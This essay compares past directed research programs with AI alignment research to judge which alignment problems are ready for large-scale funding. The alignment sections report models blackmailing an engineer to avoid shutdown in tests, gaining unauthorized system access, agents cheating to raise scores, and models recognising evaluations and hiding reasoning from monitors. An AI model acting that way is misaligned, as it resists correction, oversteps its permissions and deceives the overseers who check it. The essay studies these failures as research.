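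In October 1942, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for each bomb. He expected an answer like 25% or 50%, but they told him "within a factor of ten". Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

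He responded by paying for several routes at once. The chemist James Conant, who helped oversee the project, had warned that anyone who dropped a method early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project built reactors to make plutonium and plants to separate uranium by two methods. At the Los Alamos laboratory, most designers worked on a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium or uranium into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

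In the spring of 1944, the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, it would have started reacting too soon and fizzled. The Manhattan Project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun on July 17, when an implosion bomb still "looked like a long shot", according to a Department of Energy history. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks. The uranium plants were in trouble too, so General Leslie Groves, who led the project, added a separation method that it had earlier rejected. Engineers then ran all three methods in series, each further enriching the uranium from the one before. The project successfully tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945.

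Groves could overcome much of the uncertainty by spending more, because it was mostly about quantities and methods. If a bomb needed more uranium than expected, he could build a larger plant. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that construction took about two-thirds of the $1.83 billion the United States spent, while Los Alamos and other research took only 8%. More money could not have done the same for the cancer virus program, because its scientists didn't know whether the viruses they were looking for existed.

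Ord also treats the war as a natural experiment, since all five major powers worked on a bomb. They began with much the same published physics, but only the United States had one before 1949. German researchers measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, so they ruled out the material the Americans used in their reactors. Soviet researchers measured it correctly but considered only an inefficient reactor layout. A program can therefore fail even when its field is ready, for lack of money, industry or a second team to catch a mistake.

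### The three years before the project

Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard had warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939. For the next three years the work was stuck in what Ord calls a "badly run, resource-poor committee". In 1941 the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report showing that a bomb was practical, and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. The US government spent about $15 million in those three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

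Some writers on alignment cite this delay as a warning against waiting for certainty, but the officials had a hard decision to make. The physicists who called a bomb feasible were also asking for funding, and the subject was too new for there to be independent experts. The engineers whom the government added to a review committee refused to estimate the cost because they had too little data. The physicist Arthur Compton then suggested hundreds of millions of dollars. The British report had put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

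A huge program in 1939 would also have had little to build. Nobody had yet isolated plutonium, and American scientists did not consider the kind of uranium bomb that eventually worked until the British told them about it in 1941. In the meantime, the physicists lacked the modest sums they needed for experiments. The delay is therefore a good argument for funding cheap experiments promptly, but a weaker one for starting a large directed program before anyone knows what it should build.

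Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to the comparison itself, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, whereas the heads of a few companies decide when to release AI models. The harm from those models comes later, when people misuse them. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these dangers, and talk of a wartime race makes that less likely.

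Gibbons is mainly criticizing comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and the "Manhattan Projects" she cites are efforts to be the first to build advanced AI. Her argument applies less to using the original Manhattan Project to study how research programs succeed. But the bomb is an unusual example even for that purpose, because a single government wanted it at almost any price during a world war. Ord similarly warns readers to treat the history as another traveler's account of "a nearby land" rather than as a map.

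### Apollo

Apollo began with the firmest knowledge of any of these programs. In February 1961, three months before President Kennedy announced the goal, a NASA working group concluded that a safe flight to the Moon required "no invention or breakthrough", according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*. The group expected a landing between 1968 and 1971.

When Kennedy spoke, the United States had made only one human spaceflight, which lasted 15 minutes. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket designer, said a Moon landing needed a tenfold improvement over the Soviet Union's rockets. He considered this an advantage because neither country had such a rocket, so the United States could start even with the Soviet Union.

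NASA also had not decided whether to fly a huge rocket straight to the Moon or have smaller craft meet in space along the way. Six months after the speech, Kennedy's science adviser complained that none of the crucial hardware had gotten beyond the study phase, and NASA took almost another year to choose a route. The working group estimated that a lunar landing program would cost $7 billion, while a White House panel had recently estimated $34 billion to $46 billion. A field can evidently be ready before anyone has settled the design or the cost, as long as engineers can work out what each design would require.

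The working group's verdict sounds much like advisers' verdict on the artificial heart three years later. Both groups were assessing programs their own agencies wanted. But NASA could calculate how much thrust it needed and was already developing larger rockets, whereas the heart institute had no suitable lining for its pump. A sponsor who hears that only engineering remains should ask which parts already work and how far they fall short of what the program needs.

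### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA, about 3 billion chemical units long. When scientists first seriously discussed the idea in 1985, many thought it "crazy or, at best, premature", according to *The Human Genome Project* by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes one critic, Martin Rechsteiner, calling it "bad science" and "hyped science".

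When the Human Genome Project was being planned, scientists knew how DNA carries inherited information and could read short stretches of it, but no one had read a continuous stretch longer than about 200,000 units. The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) said that the necessary capabilities "do not yet exist" but that "the broad outlines of how they could be developed are clear".

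The committee behind it therefore advised the government to postpone large-scale sequencing and not to build large sequencing centers yet. Researchers would first map the genome, finding where genes and other fragments lie along each chromosome. Competing groups would improve the technology in steps of five to ten times and test it on stretches of about a million units. The committee recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years. One member, James Watson, had predicted that the cancer money would fund mediocrity. He later led the NIH's part of the project.

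The project, which formally began in 1990, largely followed this advice. In 1996 NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, began a two-year trial in which six centers would sequence about 3% of human DNA. It would expand the work only if the centers proved fast, accurate and cheap enough. By February 1999 researchers had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, but they had the necessary machines and software, and the project's leaders decided to increase output tenfold within months. The best laboratories could read about 1,000 units of DNA a day in the mid-1980s, and by January 2000 the project's 20 centers were together reading 1,000 a second. They finished the project in April 2003, more than two years early and under budget.

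Collins and his two coauthors credit much of the Human Genome Project's success to explicit milestones and to checks in which centers re-examined randomly chosen pieces of one another's work. The project's managers also stopped funding centers that fell behind. All three coauthors were among those managers, so they may overrate the role of management. The project was also under pressure from a private company that announced a rival effort in 1998. Still, their claims about speed, cost and accuracy are easy to check.

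The narrow goal helped too. The National Research Council's committee warned that even the complete sequence would not "by itself explain human biology". If Congress had asked the same scientists to cure inherited diseases by 2005, they would almost certainly have failed.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed, with $18 billion, to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers already had established methods for making vaccines, but the newest type uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for the patient's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. A researcher had proposed using mRNA as a drug in 1988, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify it so that the body would not reject it. No mRNA vaccine had reached the general public when the program began.

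Many experts thought that no mRNA vaccine would ever work. Even during the pandemic, some told economists advising the White House that it was fanciful to include mRNA in their plans. A vaccine from Oxford University that used a modified virus looked more promising at first. The US government supported several types of vaccine at once, so it didn't have to decide who was right. It let companies run stages of testing in parallel and paid them to manufacture doses before the results were in. Sarewitz described this in Issues in Science and Technology as "bald-faced industrial policy", because the government also paid for late-stage trials and guaranteed a market. Within months, the trials showed that the mRNA vaccines worked best.

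IFP's *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a think-tank paper, concludes from this speed that a lack of money, rather than knowledge, had held the technology back. A shortage of money was clearly a large part of the problem. Funders had turned down Karikó and Weissman's proposals, and in 2019 BioNTech, which later developed one of the two successful mRNA vaccines, was running short of cash.

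But according to the same paper, Moderna, which developed the other, greatly improved the fatty coating that carries mRNA into cells after 2013, so an earlier vaccine might not have worked as well. COVID-19 was also a much easier target than HIV, because most patients' immune systems clear the virus. The episode is better evidence that experts can badly underestimate how ready a technology is, and that quick trials are more reliable than their opinions.

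### AIDS research

AIDS research is the strongest evidence that a directed program can succeed without waiting for a mature field. When doctors reported the first cases in 1981, they did not know the cause. Federal research spending rose from a few million dollars in 1982 to about $1 billion a year a decade later. By 1996 doctors had drug combinations that controlled the virus, and American deaths from the disease fell by nearly half the following year.

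Casadevall and Fang reply that work on the new disease built on existing science. Biologists had studied retroviruses since the early twentieth century, so they could soon place HIV in a known family after French researchers isolated it in 1983. Chemists had made the first effective drug, AZT, in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. It blocks reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that Temin and Baltimore had discovered in 1970. The Food and Drug Administration approved AZT in 1987.

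Researchers could also tell very clearly whether a treatment worked. In the main trial of AZT, 19 patients on a placebo died, compared with one on the drug, and the organizers stopped the trial early. By the mid-1990s, doctors could measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood and see within weeks whether a new drug combination was working.

So AIDS researchers inherited a good deal of knowledge, but not a mature science of treatment. In 1983 nobody had a drug that worked against a retrovirus in people. AZT alone soon stopped working because the virus mutated, and patients waited nine more years for drug combinations that kept working. In 1981 the field would have failed the test of causal theory because nobody knew what caused AIDS. The sensible way to spend money then was to look for the cause, and waiting for the field to mature would have delayed that search.

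Some of that earlier work came from the cancer virus program, which had itself been premature. A program can therefore miss its goal and still leave another field better prepared. That benefit is hard to use as a reason for funding a program, because nobody in 1964 could have known that a retrovirus epidemic was coming.

AIDS research was also less centrally directed than Apollo. Drug companies developed many of the later drugs, and scientists chose many of the questions themselves. The same effort failed to produce a vaccine. Merck began testing a candidate in people in 2004, and by 2007 the results showed no benefit and the vaccine may have made some recipients worse off, according to IFP.

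### What separates the successes from the failures

The table rates each program's goal at about the time the program began, except for AIDS drugs, where it uses the year after researchers isolated the virus.

| Goal and date | Causal theory | Ground-truth signal | Technical core | Divisible goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | Mostly pass: fission understood, quantities uncertain | Pass | Fail: no proven way to make the material | Mostly pass: separate plants, but the type of plutonium ruled out one bomb design | Met in 1945 |
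| Moon landing, 1961 | Pass | Pass | Pass: rockets worked but were too small | Pass | Met in 1969 |
| Human genome, 1990 | Pass | Pass | Pass: sequencing worked but was too slow | Pass | Met in 2003 |
| COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | Mostly pass | Pass | Pass for older types, partial for mRNA | Pass | Met in 2020 |
| AIDS drugs, 1984 | Mostly pass: virus known, its behavior in patients less so | Pass | Fail: no drug worked against a retrovirus in people | Pass | Met by 1996 |
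| Cancer virus vaccine, 1971 | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Missed |
| Total artificial heart, 1964 | Partial: pumping understood, clotting not | Pass | Fail: machines worked only for hours | Fail | Missed |
| Fusion power plant, 1976 | Partial: fusion understood, heat loss not | Pass | Partial: tokamaks improving but short of breakeven | Partial | Missed, with far less money than planned |

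A clear ground-truth signal seems necessary for a program of this kind but is clearly not enough. Every program that succeeded had one, but so did the artificial heart and fusion programs, which did not succeed. The signal lets researchers notice their mistakes, as they did at Los Alamos in 1944, but it can't supply the knowledge they lack.

Having a technical core does not reliably distinguish the programs that succeeded from those that failed, because the efforts to develop the atomic bomb and AIDS drugs both succeeded without one. This is consistent with Sarewitz and Nelson, who said only that a core makes success more likely. Both efforts were also slow or very expensive.

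The causal theory criterion separates the successes from the failures most clearly. All five successes meet it fully or mostly, and none of the three failures does. But childhood leukemia research shows that researchers can sometimes do without a causal theory.

Whether planners could divide the goal into parts also separates the successful programs from the failures well, but it would have been less useful as a forecast. In 1964, the heart institute's advisers would have judged that their goal could be divided.

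These ratings are open to the same criticism. Bomb scientists in 1942 and fusion scientists in 1976 both understood the nuclear reaction but did not know some crucial quantities. The bomb gets the better rating because a larger plant could make up for a wrong estimate, while nobody knew how a larger tokamak would behave. The distinction seems fair, but it is much easier to draw now that we know how both programs turned out.

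Casadevall and Fang's explanation has a similar weakness. They count decades of retrovirus research as the foundation for AIDS drugs, but much of that research already existed when Nixon declared war on cancer. If the cancer program had found a cure by 1976, historians could have credited the 1911 discovery of a cancer-causing virus in chickens.

Eight programs are also too few to test four conditions, and people remember these eight because they succeeded spectacularly or failed expensively. A less famous program, the United States' attempt to build a nuclear-powered airplane, fits the pattern badly. It lasted 15 years and cost about $1 billion, and Kennedy canceled it in 1961, two months before he announced Apollo. Physicists understood reactors well by then, and engineers could easily measure weight and power, but they could not make a reactor and its shielding light enough to be practical.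 A fairer study would take every large program that a government started over several decades and have people who did not know the results rate each one from documents written at the time.

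## How far alignment research meets the tests of readiness

In 1971 cancer research was ready for a directed attack on childhood leukemia but not for one on human tumor viruses. Alignment research is just as uneven. Its problems range from faults that researchers can measure in today's chatbots to the supervision of systems that nobody has built yet, so it makes sense to apply the four tests to one problem at a time. Five problems cover most of the field:

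- fixing known failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear;
- making sure that good behavior carries over to situations outside the training;
- supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors;
- reading a model's internal workings;
- deciding what a system should be aligned to.

### What researchers mean by "pre-paradigmatic"

Researchers who call alignment pre-paradigmatic usually complain that the field has no accepted theory for predicting how a trained system will behave in a new situation, and that its members disagree about what would count as a solution.

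Alignment researchers disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, once drew a chart of how hard AI safety might be. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP (a notoriously difficult question in mathematics) in between. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error, and NASA could plan a Moon landing in advance, but nobody can schedule a proof before someone has had the key idea. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, uses the chart in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

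Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, wants a system whose motives keep it from going rogue even when it could do so successfully. Other researchers would settle for monitoring and containment that defeat any such attempt. Still others want AI agents to do more and more of the research, and to take it over once they outperform people at every relevant task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes and criticizes this last plan. A laboratory could fully meet one standard without convincing people who hold another.

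A post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, argues that a Manhattan Project for aligned AI would first need a limited set of agreed concepts. The designers of the atomic bomb had such a set. Their estimates of the material needed were uncertain by a factor of ten, but they agreed on what the quantity meant and knew which experiments would measure it.

Alignment researchers have no such understanding of deception, for example. They can count how often a model says something false under pressure after giving the correct answer without pressure. But whether the model is trying to deceive anyone depends on its beliefs and intentions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) includes that question among those in safety research that are hard to check.

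The forum argument is a good one against a program that divides its work among hundreds of teams, because those teams have to mean the same thing by their results. It is weaker against funding in general, because somebody has to develop the concepts, and AIDS researchers did not know the cause of the disease when their budgets began to grow. However, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that money alone can speed up the field, for reasons similar to those in the forum argument.

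The usual reply is that empirical work has turned much of alignment into what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers use shared methods to solve well-defined puzzles. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed studying how to align AI built with existing techniques, instead of waiting for new ideas about intelligence. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes this as more or less the standard approach.

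The field also has a peer-reviewed journal, Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities have agreed on a list of unsolved problems in the study of models' internal workings, published as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) catalogs the field's research agendas and estimates how many people work on them. For example, it estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on one branch of mechanistic interpretability.

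This is good evidence of shared methods, but it doesn't show that researchers share a theory. A program office can't tell from a catalog of agendas what order to pursue them in. When Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in early 2024, most did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before companies build AI as capable as people. That survey is old, and AE Studio promotes the idea that the field needs new approaches.

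*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, November 2026) describes a continuing debate about whether the standard approach to alignment does more good than harm. Critics expect its techniques to fail on superintelligent systems and, in the meantime, to help companies release products faster. Defenders think that researchers are learning things that will carry over to those systems, or at least making the next generation or two of models safe to use.

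### Known, measurable failures

Many alignment failures now allow the kind of trial and error that improved the treatment of childhood leukemia.

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten alignment failures in much smaller open models. The failures included sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in which a system exploits the measure of success, as the CoastRunners boat did.

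For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote down a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It never saw the test questions. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result the method closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

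For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. Results from training against a single benchmark did not carry over.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the human researchers tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The 28 humans each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, and they spent up to eight hours on their own proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result for each failure was the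 best of about 150 attempts.

With good feedback, the agents could work by trial and error and did not need much theory. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, and runs that explored more widely did no better.

Scores for following detailed instructions fell after each of the ten repairs, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases, and the experiment's check for side effects was too coarse to reject drops of that size. Repairing one failure can also make another worse, which complicates any plan to give each failure to a separate contractor. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a smaller trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 addressed all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the repaired model reached 65% on simulated audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full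 alignment training.

Companies have not eliminated failures that they know about. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to weak operational security and two faults that the company had already described in earlier models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's newest model is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Researchers can make steady progress on such failures, but so far they have only reduced them.

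### Whether a better score means a safer model

A few years ago, researchers could not be sure that safety benchmarks measured safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' general capability with their scores on safety benchmarks and found that many of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which Ren's team called safetywashing.

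Researchers have since built tests that separate the two better. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers otherwise, so a model does not fail just because it lacks knowledge. Chen and colleagues used MASK to measure deception. They also left out benchmarks on which a model's starting score was close to zero, since the model might lack the ability to do the task.

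Greater capability now also distorts results because models can recognize when they are being tested, a problem vaccine researchers don't have with viruses. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehavior on Anthropic's tests but had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition, the model misbehaved more.

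### Whether good behavior carries over

No company can test a model in every situation, so alignment training is useful only if it also improves behavior in situations the training examples didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models the year before. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

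The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test in which the AI resisted temptation, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on a quite different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, worked better. With 1/28 as much text, the model improved just as much on the original test and did better in the audits. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. That model almost stopped blackmailing people but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models, which is another reason its perfect score was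 misleading.

The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories related to blackmail.

As a preliminary explanation, Kutasov and colleagues think that where alignment training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave.

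Both results suggest that the text a model is trained on earlier affects what it learns from alignment training. They don't yet let anyone predict what a new method will do, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why training on documents works better than training on conversations.

Seven months later, evidence from the same company was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the effects of alignment training often generalize poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because some methods generalize far better than others, but researchers find out which ones do by trying them.

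Alignment researchers also can't test the case that matters most, in which a system could succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith distinguishes such dangerous situations from safe ones. Researchers can study a model in safe situations and must then predict how it will behave in dangerous ones. HIV vaccine researchers had a similar problem because they lacked a good test animal. Alignment researchers have to test on today's weaker models, and nobody knows how closely these resemble future systems.

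### Supervising systems that are more capable than people

Most alignment training depends on someone who can recognize good work. Once a system's work is too complicated for people to judge, training may reward work that only looks good, and the score will keep rising anyway.

Researchers study this problem by having a weak model stand in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. But such experiments need questions with known answers so that researchers can measure how much the strong model learned. The results therefore show which methods help a weak supervisor with problems that people can already solve.

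In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, LessWrong author frmsaul (2026) says that some questions are hard to turn into a score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Cotton-Barratt (2026) observes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing the measure is often the hardest part of an alignment experiment.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases in which researchers at Arcadia Impact let agents work on alignment tasks unsupervised. The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores, or raised them in ways that missed the point of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of proposed code changes, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened.

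The errors may also be hard to reduce by combining evidence. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would use many pieces of evidence to argue that the system is safe. Suppose each of ten tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all fail together because they depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still 10%.

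*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the second case is closer to the truth, because studies share assumptions and methods, human researchers share biases, and AI agents share training. A safety argument could then be badly wrong even if no individual result was wrong and no AI had sabotaged anything.

Monitoring has a similar limit. The forum post *Returning to ARC* says that even optimists expect monitoring to fail once people can no longer recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out to them. It adds that nobody knows when that will happen, and that the various methods may all fail at about the same time.

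Alignment research lacks a ground-truth signal. The cancer virus laboratories also lacked an accepted way to confirm a discovery, but they knew they lacked one. Supervisors who can't judge an AI system's work may see results that look good and have no reason to doubt them.

### What expert agreement is worth to a funder

Without a measurement, a program office has to rely on experts to judge which projects are promising. Baig and colleagues tested how well this works. They had an AI model write research proposals and asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

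Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the two ratings differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers agree on 77% of these.

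The highest-scoring AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even that result may be partly luck. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The 77% is a best case for choosing grants, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs with a large gap and high confidence. Many funding decisions are much closer. Suppose the experts have a shared view of which proposal is better, and each independently picks that one with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 77% implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time, but agreement of 53% implies about 62%. A majority vote of five experts at the 62% level would be right about 72% of the time.

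A larger panel therefore helps, as long as its members make different mistakes. If they share an assumption about which methods will work on future systems, more votes will make the office more confident but not more accurate. "Right" here means in line with other experts, because Baig and colleagues could not find out which projects would have succeeded.

In fairness to the experts, they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, according to a calculation by a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE*. Reviewers in other fields disagree too. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found that reviewers who read the same applications for cancer research grants hardly agreed at all. But cancer researchers eventually learn from results in patients which ideas were good, while a sponsor of research on supervising superhuman systems may not find out until such systems exist.

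Models do much better when someone else has already defined success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight fixed AI research problems, each with a score, and measured how well they chose experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempts with less than half as much computing. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AI agents will speed up the measurable parts of alignment well before they can identify which unmeasurable parts a sponsor should fund.

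### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle let researchers read its goals directly instead of inferring them from behavior that the model might adjust for a test.

For years the most ambitious researchers hoped to take a model apart into understandable components and explain how these produce its behavior. Two leading teams have moved away from that aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned to problems it could help solve directly, measuring its progress regularly. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favors work likely to affect safety within about 18 months.

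A skeptic could call this shift a retreat from a theory that was never developed. It also resembles the heart institute's move from the total artificial heart to the assist pump, which was more useful. Interpretability researchers helped show that Sonnet 4.5's score was misleading, and Lindsey's team now investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents.

Alignment researchers can also check some of their methods with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, and three of the four teams succeeded. The organizers could verify the teams' answers because they had chosen the goal themselves. Goals that arise by accident may be harder to find, and researchers have no known answer to check their findings against.

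Such tools are increasingly needed because an easier source of evidence is becoming less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A source of evidence can therefore become less reliable while the field is improving, which did not happen in any of the historical programs.

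### Deciding what a system should be aligned to

Engineers can measure whether a model follows a written set of principles, and Kutasov, Li and their colleagues have shown that they can train models to follow such a set more closely. But no experiment can show that the principles are the right ones, because people disagree about values and would still disagree if every technical problem were solved. Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule calls for fairly uncontroversial criteria of success. Deciding which principles are right fails that rule more clearly than teaching children to read does.

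A program could avoid part of the difficulty by setting a more modest goal. Carlsmith starts with systems that follow instructions, which leaves the choice of values to whoever gives the instructions. This makes the technical goal much clearer, but someone still has to decide whose instructions count and what the system should refuse to do. Neither a program office nor alignment researchers have special competence to decide that. Even following instructions requires some judgment about what people want. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but still has great trouble working out what the user meant.

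### The results

The table rates each problem as it stood in December 2026.

| Problem | Causal theory | Ground-truth signal | Technical core | Divisible goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures, such as sycophancy | Partial: researchers know roughly why they arise but find remedies by trial and error | Mostly pass: several benchmarks and audits together, though models may recognize a test | Pass: training methods work and keep improving | Mostly pass: teams can work separately, but one repair can undo another |
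| Good behavior in new situations | Partial: a plausible explanation that cannot yet predict results | Partial: audits work for safe situations, not for dangerous ones | Partial: teaching reasons works on the models tested so far | Partial: methods have combined well so far, but nobody can say which set is complete |
| Supervising more capable systems | Fail: no accepted account of when supervision breaks down | Fail: only stand-ins with known answers | Partial: methods work on the stand-ins | Fail: separate safety checks can share the same flaw |
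| Reading internal workings | Fail for a full explanation of a model | Partial: planted goals can be checked, natural ones cannot | Partial: useful for monitoring and investigations | Mostly pass: many teams can study the same model |
| What to align to | Fail: no agreed theory of what a system should value | Fail: no observation can settle it | Partial: companies can write principles and train models on them | Fail: whose instructions count affects everything else |

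Only work on known failures is roughly as ready as the Human Genome Project was when it began. It has a method that works and a score that most people accept, so a government could direct it now. Research on new situations and on models' internals looks more like fusion research in 1976, which had made real progress and had some good measurements but could not reliably predict the next result. Researchers on the other two problems are in a worse position than the designers of the artificial heart were in 1964, who could at least see when a device had failed.

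Whether the parts of the field that fail the tests matter most depends on how dangerous systems will go wrong. If those systems fail in ways researchers already recognize, the part of the field that is ready covers much of the danger. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, since Anthropic traced them partly to faults it had described before.

But the case for a program on the scale of Apollo rests mainly on systems that people can no longer check, and the field fails the most important test for those systems. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no benchmark, because they are too new or seem too minor in today's models, but could become dangerous in later ones. Anthropic's incidents are poor evidence about such faults because its investigators could still recognize what had gone wrong.

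## Whether more money would speed up alignment research

Most people who want a large alignment budget start by pointing out how few researchers the field has. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in a March 2023 essay, soon before he joined OpenAI. He counted about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 employees worked on aligning systems that people could no longer supervise. Aschenbrenner wanted billion-dollar efforts as ambitious as Operation Warp Speed.

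His argument has four premises: the field is tiny for the size of the problem, good work goes undone because nobody is paying for it, money would bring in able machine-learning researchers and the computing power they need, and more work by such people would bring a solution closer.

He defended the last premise by pointing out that researchers could now test their ideas on real models. He wrote that the effort put into alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was hardly evidence that the problem was insoluble. That is reasonable, but GPT-4's builders could measure the model's errors throughout training and see them fall, while researchers working on aligning superhuman systems have no comparable measure of progress.

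Aschenbrenner also thought that much existing alignment research was too abstract to help with real systems, and that much of the rest would predictably fail on superhuman ones. He therefore needed funders who could find better work and better people, rather than just expand the field.

### The field since 2023

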